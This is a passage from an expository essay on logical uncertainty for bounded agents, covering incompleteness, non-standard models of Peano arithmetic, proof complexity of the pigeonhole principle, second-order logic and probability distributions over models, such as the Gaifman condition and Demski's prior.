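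Here the countermodel is familiar, but no general method can find one whenever it exists. With such a method, the agent could run it alongside a search for proofs, and one of the two would always end. That would give a test for validity, and no such test exists. There are also infinite models that no program can compute. Dean describes Michael Rabin's 1958 theorem about a version of set theory with finitely many axioms, which implies that no program can calculate which objects are members of which in any model of that theory.

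The difficulty lies in the second step of Henkin's proof, which depends on whether each new sentence is consistent with the ones already accepted. No program can determine this in general. An agent can only approximate the step, by accepting sentences provisionally and revising its choices when it finds a contradiction. If it keeps searching, it changes its mind about each sentence only finitely many times, so its guesses eventually settle on a model, though it may never know that they have.

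Considering only finite structures makes consequence harder for an agent with limited memory to confirm, even though each finite structure can be checked completely. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, so no proof system with checkable proofs is both sound and complete for those sentences.

The argument again uses halting. For any program, one can write a sentence that has a finite model if and only if the program halts, because such a model is a record of the completed run. The negation of this sentence is true in every finite structure exactly when the program never halts. A complete proof system would therefore let an agent discover that a program never halts by searching for a proof of the negation. The agent could run the program at the same time to discover whether it halts, and together the two searches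 would solve the halting problem.

| Is φ true in... | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| every structure? | A search through proofs ends | No general search |
| every finite structure? | No general search | A search through finite structures ends |

Restricting semantic consequence to finite structures also makes it useless for arithmetic. As Kaye observes, PA has no finite models, so under this definition even a contradiction follows from PA.

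### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

The obstacles so far have been searches that might never end, but the difference between proofs and models also matters when every search ends. According to the pigeonhole principle, if 11 pigeons sit in 10 holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons. We can express this without "every" or "some" by using a separate true-or-false variable for each claim of the form "pigeon i is in hole j", which gives 11 × 10 = 110 variables. Denying the principle means asserting 561 conditions: 11 that each place one pigeon in some hole, and 550 that each rule out one pair of pigeons sharing one particular hole.

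In this language, called propositional logic, a model is a row of a truth table, an assignment of "true" or "false" to every variable. A person who can count sees immediately that the principle is true, but an agent verifying it by its semantic definition would have to check 2^110 rows, or about 1.3 × 10^33. At a billion billion rows a second, this would take about 41 million years.

How much a proof shortens the work depends on the proof system. Many automated reasoning programs use resolution, which works with lists of alternatives. If one list contains a claim and another contains its negation, resolution removes that pair and combines the remaining alternatives into one list. For example, with two holes, "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2" and "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1" give "pigeon 1 is in hole 2 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1". A resolution proof of the pigeonhole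 principle starts from the conditions that deny it and continues until it produces an empty list, which is a contradiction.

Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that the shortest resolution proofs of pigeonhole principles grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the formula. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) gives a sharper lower bound on proof size of 2^(cn) for n holes, where c is some positive constant and n is large enough. These bounds describe growth and do not make the case of 11 pigeons hard. According to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, straightforward resolution proofs have length 2^n times a polynomial in n. The exponential factor is only 1,024 for 10 holes, so resolution does far better than the truth table. For 100 holes the factor is about 1.3 × 10^30.

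Frege systems are the standard textbook systems for propositional logic, with a few axiom patterns and rules such as inferring B from A and "if A then B". In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow found short proofs of the pigeonhole principle in extended Frege systems, which also allow abbreviations. If every pigeon has its own hole, we can remove the last pigeon and the last hole, moving any other pigeon in that hole to the one the removed pigeon had occupied. This leaves one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole, still with no sharing. Repeating this eventually leaves two pigeons in separate holes when there is only one hole. The proof's size is at most proportional to n^7 if each round can introduce abbreviations for the new positions. Without abbreviations, the descriptions of the positions roughly triple in length each round.

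Many logicians therefore expected the principle to be hard for ordinary Frege systems. Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, showed that it isn't, by formalising the argument from counting. If no pigeons share a hole, each additional pigeon increases the number of occupied holes by at least one, so 11 pigeons occupy at least 11 holes, but there are only 10. The difficulty was to express "the number of occupied holes" in short formulas. Buss used a method of addition from circuit design, which replaces three numbers with two that have the same sum, without passing carries from digit to digit. The resulting proofs have size at most proportional to n^20. This is far smaller than exponential growth for large n, but n^20 is larger than 2^n until n reaches 144, so a polynomial bound doesn't guarantee a shorter proof for an agent with a small problem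 and a fixed budget.

Proof length depends on which formulas a proof may contain as well as on its rules. *On Small-depth Frege Proofs for PHP* (2024) studies Frege proofs that may nest "and" and "or" only to a fixed depth. The size of the shortest such proofs again grows exponentially in a power of n, although the power shrinks as the permitted depth increases. An agent that uses the same rules as Buss but can handle only shallow formulas therefore cannot use his short proofs.

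Whether a sentence is provable within a million symbols thus depends on the proof system. Suppose two agents have the same axioms and the same budget, but one uses resolution and the other uses a system that allows counting arguments. If the pigeonhole principle is stated for enough holes, the second agent will be certain of it, while the first cannot reach a proof within the budget. The principle is still true in every row of its truth table. The first agent's uncertainty is therefore a mistake if degrees of belief should track semantic consequence, but it may be entirely reasonable if they should track what the agent can prove within its limits.

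The choice among standard textbook systems matters less, because a proof in one Frege system has a counterpart in any other that is at most polynomially longer. But nobody has shown whether abbreviations can make proofs exponentially shorter in general, although Buss thought it natural to conjecture that they can. Nobody knows of a system that gives every propositional truth a proof of polynomial size, either. Cook and Reckhow showed that such a system exists if and only if NP = co-NP. Whether the two classes are equal is an open problem, but most specialists expect that they are not.

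## What do the incompleteness theorems separate?

Every valid propositional formula has a proof, even if the proof is too long for anyone to write down, but some truths about the natural numbers have no proof in PA. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct a true arithmetical sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. The sentence is first-order, so by the completeness theorem it isn't a semantic consequence of PA. In first-order logic, incompleteness therefore separates truth in the natural numbers from both provability and semantic consequence, which still coincide with each other.

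### Three theorems about arithmetic

Gödel's theorems apply to any theory T that is consistent, has axioms a computer can list, and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, seven axioms about 0, successor, addition and multiplication are enough for the first theorem, without induction. The standard proofs of the second theorem need slightly more arithmetic.

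- **Gödel's first incompleteness theorem**, as Rosser strengthened it in 1936: some sentence in T's language is independent of T.
- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem**: T does not prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses T's consistency.
- **Tarski's undefinability theorem**: no formula in the language of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of the true arithmetical sentences.

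The first theorem does not hold for arithmetic without multiplication. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that a theory of the natural numbers with addition alone proves or refutes every sentence in its language.

For PA, the proof of the first theorem goes as follows.

1. Give every formula and every proof a code number. A program can check proofs, so some arithmetical formula expresses "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y". For each particular pair of numbers, PA correctly proves or refutes this formula.
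2. For any formula A(x), one can construct a sentence D such that PA proves "D if and only if A is true of D's code". This is the diagonal lemma. If A(x) is "no number codes a proof of the sentence with code x", the lemma produces a sentence G, and PA proves that G is equivalent to "G has no PA proof".
3. If PA proved G, it could verify that proof and so prove "G has a PA proof", which is equivalent to not-G. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof.
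4. G is equivalent to exactly this, so G is true.
5. PA's axioms are true in N and its rules preserve truth, so PA doesn't prove the false sentence not-G either.

The lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against taking literally the common description of G as a sentence that "says of itself" that it is unprovable.

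The second theorem follows because PA can carry out step 3, which is elementary reasoning about finite strings. PA therefore proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it does not.

Tarski's theorem also uses the diagonal lemma. Suppose some formula True(x) picked out the true sentences. The lemma would then give a sentence that is true if and only if True(x) fails for its code, which would make it true if and only if it isn't true. So no such formula exists. But there is a formula for "x is the code of a provable sentence", so the provable sentences and the true ones cannot be the same. Gödel first reached incompleteness this way in 1930. This argument shows that some true sentence is unprovable in PA, but it doesn't give an example.

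The theorem rules out a single formula that defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but there is one for Σ1 sentences, another for Π1 sentences, and so on up the arithmetical hierarchy. An agent that can only use the language of PA can therefore state the general hypothesis "every sentence I am sure of has a proof", but it can state "every sentence I am sure of is true" only for sentences at a given level of the hierarchy.

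### Where a true sentence fails

In the phrase "true but unprovable", "true" means true in N. G has no proof because it is false in some other models of PA and so does not follow from PA's axioms, not because the rules of proof miss a consequence of those axioms.

Henkin's construction produces such a model. PA doesn't prove G, so adding not-G to PA creates no contradiction, and the enlarged theory has a model. In that model G is false, so some object p satisfies the formula "p codes a proof of G". But PA proves of each ordinary number 0, 1, 2, ... that it does not code a proof of G, so p is an extra object, larger than all of them. It doesn't correspond to any real proof, because a real proof is a finite list and has an ordinary number as its code.

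Logicians call a model of PA with extra objects non-standard. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (2012), a dialogue about how to single out the natural numbers, the shape of these models emerges from a few applications of ordinary arithmetic:

- The object p has a successor p + 1 and a predecessor p − 1, and these have successors and predecessors of their own. Counting down from p never reaches 0, since otherwise p would be an ordinary number. So p belongs to a chain that is infinite in both directions, like the integers.
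- The sum p + p is larger than p + 1, p + 2 and so on, so it lies in a higher chain. Half of p, rounded down if necessary, lies in a lower one.
- Between any two chains there is a third, which contains the midpoint of an object from one and an object from the other.

So there is no first or last chain, and no chain comes immediately after another. In a countable model (one no larger than the set of natural numbers), the ordinary numbers come first, followed by one copy of the integers for each fraction, arranged in the same order as the fractions.

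All countable non-standard models have this order, but they differ in how their objects add and multiply. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) shows that there are as many of these models as there are real numbers. One can see why by repeatedly applying the first incompleteness theorem. PA has an independent sentence, and one can add either that sentence or its negation as an axiom. Each of the two resulting theories also has an independent sentence, so there are four theories at the next stage, then eight, and so on. Each infinite sequence of choices gives a different theory with a model of its own.

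Adding more axioms cannot remove all the non-standard models. Suppose we take every first-order sentence that is true in N as an axiom, although no computer could list these sentences. We then add a new name c and the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1" and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and N satisfies any finite number of them if c names a large enough number. So the theory is consistent and has a model. This model agrees with N about every first-order sentence of arithmetic but contains an object larger than every ordinary number.

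### No program can run a non-standard model

The order of a non-standard model is easy to describe, but its arithmetic is not. In 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that N is the only countable model of PA that is computable. As *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) explains, a model is computable if ordinary numbers can code its objects and programs can do its arithmetic on those codes. In a non-standard model, no program can compute either addition or multiplication.

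The proof for addition turns a computable model into a program that cannot exist.

1. Number all programs and run each one on its own text. Some answer "yes", some answer "no", and the rest do neither. No program can sort all programs into two groups so that every yes-answerer is in group A and every no-answerer is in group B. If such a sorter existed, one could write a program that uses it on itself, answers "no" if it lands in group A, and answers "yes" if it lands in group B. Either way, the sorter has put it in the wrong group.
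2. PA proves that for every n there is a number c with the following property. For each i below n, the i-th prime divides c if program i answers "yes" within n steps, and doesn't divide c if program i answers "no" within n steps. (To get c, multiply the primes that belong to the yes-answerers.)
3. In a non-standard model, let n be one of the extra objects. A program that really answers does so after an ordinary number of steps, which is fewer than n. So the i-th prime divides c for every yes-answerer i and for no no-answerer.
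4. If a program could add in this model, it could test whether 5, for example, divides c. It would search for an object q and a remainder r from 0 to 4 such that q + q + q + q + q + r = c. PA guarantees that these exist, so the search would end. The same test for every prime would sort the programs as in step 1, which is impossible.

An agent trying to determine whether a sentence is independent of PA therefore cannot build a non-standard model and compute sums in it, but it can still prove theorems about such models.

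Tennenbaum's theorem can't explain what "the natural numbers" means to someone who doesn't already know which numbers are finite. The explanation would define them as the computable model of PA, and a computation is a process that ends after finitely many steps. The theorem also depends on which operations count as basic. In *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, Pakhomov (2022) constructed a theory that is definitionally equivalent to PA and has a computable non-standard model. *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem* (2026) describes this equivalence as, roughly, PA with a different choice of basic symbols. But Pakhomov also proved that no theory definitionally equivalent to the set of all arithmetical truths has a computable non-standard model.

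### Evidence for "some" and evidence for "every"

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. For example, if a program halts after 97 steps, PA can prove this by going through the steps. Yudkowsky's explanation is that every model of PA contains the number 97. If the program never halts, a non-standard model may contain an extra object that counts as a halting time, and then PA cannot prove that the program runs forever.

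By contrast, PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, because a single counterexample is enough, but it leaves some true ones unproved. Some of these unproved truths look like school algebra. It is easy to prove that the equation x² + y² = 3 has no whole-number solutions. But work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich, completed in 1970, implies that some other polynomial equations also have none, although PA cannot prove it.

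This asymmetry affects what an agent should conclude on learning that a sentence is independent of PA. Suppose someone showed that Goldbach's conjecture is independent. If the conjecture were false, it would have a counterexample, and PA could use that counterexample to refute the conjecture. The conjecture would therefore have to be true, and an agent that accepted the independence result should become certain of it. By the same reasoning, an independent Σ1 sentence must be false. The twin prime conjecture allows no such inference because it is Π2, and even if it is false, PA may be unable to prove that there are only finitely many twin primes.

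Goodstein's theorem is a Π2 sentence that people cared about before anyone knew it was independent of PA. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1, the second replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove this.

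For each starting number, the claim that its Goodstein sequence reaches 0 is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it. PA therefore proves every instance of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself. Tarski began his account of consequence with this kind of gap. An agent that tracks provability in PA would eventually be certain of every instance but could still be unsure of the generalisation, though that doubt would be an error in an agent that tracks truth in N.

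### A true sentence with no short proof

For bounded agents, the length of a proof matters as well as its existence. The diagonal lemma produces a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "S has no PA proof shorter than 10^100 symbols".

S is true if PA is consistent. Suppose S had a PA proof shorter than 10^100 symbols. PA could verify that proof, so it would also prove that S has such a proof. That is equivalent to not-S, so PA would be inconsistent.

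**PA proves S, but only at enormous length.** There are finitely many strings shorter than 10^100 symbols, so S can be proved in PA by checking case by case that none of them is a proof of S. A shorter proof than this may exist, but since S is true, every PA proof of S has at least 10^100 symbols.

**Adding the consistency of PA gives a short proof.** The argument that S is true takes a few sentences and assumes only one thing that PA does not prove, which is that PA is consistent. Writing the argument out in PA takes more work, because it requires formalising the claim that PA can verify its own proofs. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, puts the hardest part of the corresponding work for Gödel's second theorem at about a dozen pages. A proof of S from PA and its consistency is therefore long by human standards but far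 shorter than 10^100 symbols.

If we replace 10^100 with a much larger number that is still easy to write, such as 10^(10^100), the short proof hardly grows, while the shortest PA proof exceeds the new limit. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that no computable function limits how much the extra axiom can shorten proofs. Let Con be the sentence that PA is consistent, and let ψ be any sentence. From PA and Con, "Con or ψ" follows almost immediately. PA alone proves "Con or ψ" exactly when PA with not-Con proves ψ. As with valid sentences, a computable limit on the length of the PA proof would give a test for provability from PA with not-Con. No such test exists for a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic.

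Both examples are artificial, since nobody needs to know S for its own sake, but they show that a limited agent can gain a great deal by trusting a theory as well as using it. If an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that PA is consistent and has checked the short proof of "if PA is consistent, then S", it should be at least 99.9 per cent sure of S. An agent that accepts only what it can derive in PA will never become certain of S, because the PA proof is too long to fit in the universe.

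How much the agent must trust a theory depends on the claim. Consistency is enough for Π1 sentences, because a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic refutes every false Π1 sentence and so cannot also prove it. An agent that believes only that ZFC is consistent may therefore rely on a ZFC proof of Goldbach's conjecture. But consistency is not enough for Σ1 sentences. PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is consistent, yet it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in PA will find one. An agent that relied on this theory could wait forever for the program to halt.

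For claims beyond Π1, the agent needs to believe that the theory is sound, at least for those claims. Logicians express this belief through reflection principles, which consist of sentences of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". An agent that accepts them can adopt φ as soon as it learns that a proof exists, without writing the proof out. By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a sentence about itself only when it already proves φ.

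The agent must therefore get its trust from somewhere else. One source is the observation that N satisfies PA's axioms, which can be turned into a consistency proof in set theory. Another is Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof, which extends induction from the natural numbers to a longer ordering. Gödel remarked in a 1951 lecture that anyone who sees with certainty that some axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and so knows something that the axioms do not prove. One can add their consistency as a new axiom, but the enlarged theory doesn't prove its own consistency either, so one can repeat the step indefinitely. Moving to stronger theories is compatible with the non-uniform version of Hilbert's thesis, but it doesn't settle which theories the agent should trust.

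### Does second-order logic help?

First-order PA allows induction only for properties that a formula can express, and in a non-standard model no formula expresses "is one of the ordinary numbers". Second-order logic can state induction for all properties in one axiom: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then every number has it. Since 0 is ordinary and the successor of every ordinary number is ordinary, the axiom implies that every number is ordinary. This rules out the extra chains, so N is the only model, apart from copies of it under other names.

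With these axioms, an arithmetical sentence is a semantic consequence if and only if it is true in N, so G is a consequence. But provability no longer matches consequence. If a program could list all the second-order consequences of the axioms, then for every arithmetical sentence φ, either φ or not-φ would appear on the list, and we could solve the halting problem by waiting to see which one appeared.

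| Logic | Notions that coincide for arithmetical sentences | Notion that differs |
|---|---|---|
| First-order PA | Provability and semantic consequence | Truth in N |
| Second-order axioms, with "every property" taken literally | Semantic consequence and truth in N | Provability |

The philosopher Robert Black objected on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics that second-order premises can entail a conclusion "without there being any earthly way of our discovering that this is the case". The logician Stephen Simpson (1999), in *second-order logic is a myth*, questioned Black's use of "undecidability" to describe this. The word usually means only that no program can decide what follows, and first-order logic is undecidable in that sense too. Unlike first-order logic, second-order logic has no search procedure that confirms every consequence.

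Henkin found a way to recover completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* distinguishes two ways of reading "for every set of objects". On the standard reading, the phrase covers all sets of objects in the domain. On the reading that Henkin's semantics adopts, each model comes with its own range of sets, which must contain every set that a formula of the language can define but may omit others. Second-order logic then behaves like a first-order theory with two kinds of object, numbers and sets of numbers, and the completeness theorem applies. But a model may now omit the set that contains just the ordinary numbers. The argument that ruled out the extra chains relied on that set, so non-standard models are possible again.

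The two readings use the same axioms and rules, so an agent can derive the same sentences under either. The axioms about sets let it derive more than it could in first-order PA, including the consistency of PA. ZFC, a first-order theory, proves even more about numbers.

### Logic or set theory?

Philosophers have long disputed whether the standard reading is available to anyone. W. V. Quine described second-order logic as set theory in sheep's clothing. On his view, saying "every property" makes a claim about which sets exist, and such claims belong to mathematics. Turner (2018), in *What's So Bad about Second-Order Logic?*, blames this argument for most philosophers' distrust of the subject. In Quine's favour, there is a second-order sentence with only logical vocabulary that is valid if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. An agent that targeted second-order consequence would therefore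 have to form beliefs about the sizes of infinite sets to know which sentences are logical truths.

In *On Second-Order Logic* (1975), the logician George Boolos defended the view that second-order logic is logic. He asked why a system should need a complete proof procedure to count as logic. First-order logic has no decision procedure, but the part of it that uses only one-place predicates does, and nobody concludes that only this part is logic. In 1984 he added that one can read second-order sentences as plural claims, without mentioning sets. "Some critics admire only one another" is about critics, not a set of critics, and no first-order sentence about critics and admiration expresses it. Similarly, one can read the induction axiom as the claim that any numbers that include 0 and the successor of each of them include all the natural numbers.

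In *Metalogic and the Overgeneration Argument*, Florio and Incurvati (2019) say the main objection to second-order logic comes from its entanglement with mathematics, as in the case of the continuum hypothesis. They prove that this entanglement depends on the semantics one uses to describe the logic. For people who already understand "every property" or plural talk, this result weakens Quine's argument, but it doesn't give anyone a way to find the logic's consequences.

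Yudkowsky's 2012 dialogue recommends second-order logic as the way to single out the numbers. In *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), the economist Steven Landsburg objected to a related post. Yudkowsky wanted to explain what numbers are by what follows from their axioms, but one cannot tell what follows from second-order axioms without first understanding what they mean. According to Landsburg, this approach only replaces the problem of accounting for numbers with that of accounting for sets.

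Yudkowsky took up the dispute in *Second-Order Logic* (2013), again as a dialogue. One speaker imagines watching a machine that searches for a contradiction in PA. He expects it will never halt, so he believes physical time contains only ordinary moments, and he thinks he needs second-order logic to say this. The other replies that first-order set theory proves PA consistent and so supports the same prediction. The first speaker answers that he also expects a machine searching for a contradiction in set theory to run forever, and would expect the same for any stronger theory he came to trust. He cannot explain how to program an AI to reason this way, and his opponent suggests that "second-order logic is how first-order set theory feels from the inside".

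The first speaker is right that his expectations go beyond any particular first-order theory. An agent with this attitude treats truth in N as its target and each theory as a partial guide to it. But whenever it derives a prediction, it uses axioms and rules that a machine could check, and a first-order theory with the same axioms would give the same derivation. Second-order logic helps the agent say which numbers it means, but it doesn't make the truths about them easier to find.

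### How hard each notion is to compute

Replacing N with a finite structure removes incompleteness, but deciding sentences can still be impractical. *Incompleteness Without Infinity* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, discusses arithmetic on a clock with a prime number of hours. Its elementary results are sound and easy to verify. Gödel's theorems don't apply to the clock, because even the seven basic axioms require that counting up from 0 never returns to an earlier number. A program can decide any sentence about the clock by trying every case. This doesn't contradict Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which is about truth in all finite structures at once, not in one of them. But trying every case takes about m^q checks if the clock has m hours and the sentence has q nested quantifiers. With about 2^67 hours and four quantifiers, that is nearly 5 × 10^80 checks.

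Deciding what is true in N gets harder with each level of quantifiers. A device that answered every halting question would settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other Σ1 or Π1 claim. For the twin prime conjecture, one could ask it whether there is a pair above 1, above 2 and so on, but if the conjecture is true, the questions never end. A second device that answered halting questions about programs with access to the first would settle the conjecture. Each further level of quantifiers requires another device, and no finite number of them covers all arithmetical truths. This is closely related to Tarski's theorem, since a formula for truth would have to belong to some level.

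An agent that can't decide a question may still be able to guess and revise, as with the choices in Henkin's construction. For "does PA prove φ?", it can answer "no" until it finds a proof, so it changes its answer at most once. The last column of the table shows where some program can reach the right answer this way for every sentence of the given kind, changing its answer only finitely many times for each.

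| Question | Can a program always decide it? | Which answers can a search always confirm? | Can revised guesses always end up right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does φ have a PA proof shorter than a given length? | Yes, though often not in practice | Both | Yes |
| Is φ true in one given finite structure? | Yes, though often not in practice | Both | Yes |
| Does PA prove φ? Equivalently, is φ true in every model of PA? | No | "Yes" | Yes |
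| Is φ a consequence of the second-order axioms under Henkin's semantics? | No | "Yes" | Yes |
| Is φ true in N, if φ is Σ1? | No | "Yes" | Yes |
| Is φ true in N, if φ is Π1? | No | "No" | Yes |
| Is φ true in N, if φ is Π2? | No | Neither | No |
| Is φ true in N, for any arithmetical φ? | No | Neither | No |
| Is φ a consequence of the second-order axioms under the standard semantics? | No | Neither | No |

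## Can probabilities be defined over models?

The group axioms don't determine whether multiplication commutes. But if someone picks a group at random by some stated method, "multiplication commutes" has a definite probability, which is the chance of picking a commutative group. The semantic approach to logical uncertainty does the same for any theory T by spreading a total weight of 1 over the models of T. The probability of a sentence is then the total weight of the models in which it is true.

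Probabilities of this kind are always coherent. In any single model of T, every theorem is true, equivalent sentences have the same truth value, and if φ is true, exactly one of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not-ψ" is true. Averaging over models preserves these properties. Conversely, every coherent assignment that is certain of T comes from some weighting of T's models. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) credits this result to Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964).

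It is simpler to put the weights on complete, consistent theories than on models. Such a theory contains either φ or not-φ for every sentence φ. Each model determines one such theory, the set of sentences true in it, and by the completeness theorem each such theory has a model. The same probabilities can still be assigned to sentences, because two models with the same true sentences contribute to those probabilities in the same way.

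*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) uses a tree to get from probabilities to weights. It lists all the sentences of the language, divides the total weight between the first sentence and its negation, divides each share between the second sentence and its negation, and so on. For groups, if the list begins with "multiplication commutes" and "there are fewer than six elements", the weights after two steps might be as follows.

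| | Fewer than six elements | Six or more elements |
|---|---|---|
| Commutes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Doesn't commute | 0 | 0.3 |

Every group with fewer than six elements is commutative, so the axioms force only one of the four shares to be zero. The other three can take any values that add up to 1. For every sentence, an endless path down the tree contains either the sentence or its negation, so a consistent path is a complete theory. Probability theorists usually have to assume that weights on infinitely many possibilities behave well in the limit. Hutter and colleagues can prove it here, because any infinite set of sentences with no common model has a finite subset with no common model.

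An agent with such probabilities is still logically omniscient, so if it is certain of PA, it can be uncertain only about sentences independent of PA. Its doubt about Goldbach's conjecture would therefore be nothing like a mathematician's. If PA neither proves nor refutes the conjecture, the conjecture is true, so the agent can doubt it only by giving probability to non-standard models in which some extra object counts as an even number that is not the sum of two primes.

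### The Gaifman condition

An agent that wants its probabilities to track the ordinary numbers must keep weight off such models. The Gaifman condition requires that, for every formula φ(x),

P(for every x, φ(x)) = lim P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)) as n → ∞.

The left side can never be larger than the right, because the general statement implies every finite set of its instances. The condition requires the two sides to be equal. Gaifman and Snir (1982) state an equivalent condition for "some" instead of "every" in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*.

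An example from Hutter and colleagues shows that coherence alone does not guarantee this. The example uses a language with symbols for 0 and "the next number", plus one new predicate B.

1. Build a model from the ordinary numbers together with one extra chain of objects that is infinite in both directions, like the integers.
2. Let B be true of everything except a single object c in the extra chain.
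3. Put all the weight on this model.

Every ordinary number satisfies B, so B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on all have probability 1, and so does the conjunction of any finite number of them. But "every x satisfies B" has probability 0, because c does not satisfy B and the sentence is therefore false in the model. The Gaifman condition fails, since its left side is 0 and its right side is 1.

The same thing can happen to an agent that is certain of all of PA. Let φ(x) be "x does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". PA proves each instance, so each has probability 1. Since PA does not prove its own consistency, there are models of PA in which some extra object codes such a "proof", and the agent may assign these models total probability 1. The probability axioms therefore allow the agent to be certain that PA is inconsistent while also being certain, for each particular number, that it does not code a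 proof of 0 = 1.

This affects what an agent can learn from instances. Suppose an agent gives weight 1/2 to the model with the hidden exception c and 1/2 to a model in which everything satisfies B. The agent is already certain of every instance, so checking a billion of them leaves its probability for the general claim at 1/2. By contrast, suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a coin always lands heads and a 90 per cent chance that it is fair. After ten heads in a row, the probability that it always lands heads is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/1,024), or about 99.1 per cent, and it approaches 1 as the run continues.

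Hutter and colleagues prove that confidence in a general claim approaches 1 as its instances are observed if and only if the Gaifman condition holds for the claim and the claim starts with a positive probability. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair satisfies the Gaifman condition, because the probability of n heads in a row, 1/2^n, shrinks to 0 as n grows. But they give probability 0 to the coin always landing heads, so no run of heads can persuade them that it does. Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatic to give probability 0 to a consistent sentence, because no evidence can raise it.

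In pure arithmetic, the Gaifman condition leaves an agent that is certain of PA with no uncertainty: every arithmetical sentence gets probability 1 if it is true in N and 0 if it is false. For Δ0 sentences, this follows from certainty of PA alone, because PA proves or refutes each of them. The result extends to all other sentences by induction on the number of quantifiers. If "for every x, φ(x)" is true, all its instances have probability 1, and by the condition so does the general statement. If it is false, some instance has probability 0, and so does the general statement.

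By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula can define these probabilities. The Gaifman condition also requires "PA is inconsistent" to have probability 0, even though the sentence is consistent with PA. That is the right answer in arithmetic, but it means that an agent satisfying the condition cannot give positive probability to every sentence consistent with its axioms.

### Four constructions

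Gaifman's approach starts by assigning probabilities to sentences without quantifiers. Let H(n) mean that toss n lands heads, and suppose each toss independently has probability p of heads, with p strictly between 0 and 1. Any particular sequence of k heads and l tails then has probability p^k(1 − p)^l. Gaifman and Snir show that these values and the Gaifman condition fix the probability of every sentence, however many quantifiers it has. "Every toss lands heads" has probability 0, the limit of p^n as n grows. For any given toss, "some later toss lands heads" has probability 1, and so does "every toss is followed by some later toss that lands heads".

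In Gaifman and Snir's version, the language also contains arithmetic, and every model has the ordinary numbers as its domain. Pure mathematics is therefore the same in every model, and only the coin varies. This makes their theory a good account of learning from experience. They prove that if an agent keeps testing simple sentences that together distinguish all the models, its probability for any hypothesis will, with probability 1, approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. They point out that "with probability 1" here means according to the agent's own probabilities. But the agent knows every truth of arithmetic in advance, so it has no logical uncertainty.

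In 1966 Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended Gaifman's work to a logic that allows infinitely long sentences. One such sentence is "every x is 0 or 1 or 2 or ...", which excludes non-standard models. If an agent is certain of this sentence and gives each infinite conjunction the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts, it satisfies the Gaifman condition, because "every x satisfies φ" is then equivalent to "φ(0) and φ(1) and ...". However, no finite agent can write the sentence down.

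**Hutter and colleagues** use a higher-order logic with Henkin's semantics. They allow only models in which every false general claim has a counterexample that the language can name, which excludes the model with the hidden exception c. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one of these models, choose one such model for each sentence, and give the model for the i-th sentence weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights add up to 1. The resulting distribution satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives every sentence on the list a positive probability, so an agent using it can learn any general claim that is true in one of these models.

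The result depends on which things the language has names for. If the language includes the phrase "the one thing that does not satisfy B", that phrase names c, and the unwanted model becomes acceptable. The only way Hutter and colleagues knew to avoid this was to leave such phrases out. They show that this loses little, because one can paraphrase them.

**Demski.** Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* starts from a different problem. Solomonoff's method of prediction gives a string of bits a higher probability the more likely a random program is to print it. One could encode sentences as bits and apply the method directly, but *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) objects that this takes no account of what the sentences imply, so an agent that had accepted A would still give some probability to its negation. Demski's alternative builds a complete theory at random:

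1. Start with the axioms of T.
2. Draw a sentence at random, where a sentence of length n has a chance proportional to 2^(−n).
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Otherwise, discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The probability of φ is the chance that the kept sentences end up implying it. Every sentence eventually comes up and is then either kept or inconsistent with those already kept, so each infinite run produces a complete theory. This is the second step of Henkin's proof, with the sentences taken in random order. Jeremy Hahn, a mathematician who described the procedure after a workshop on the subject, considered Demski's proposal closer to satisfactory than Hutter's.

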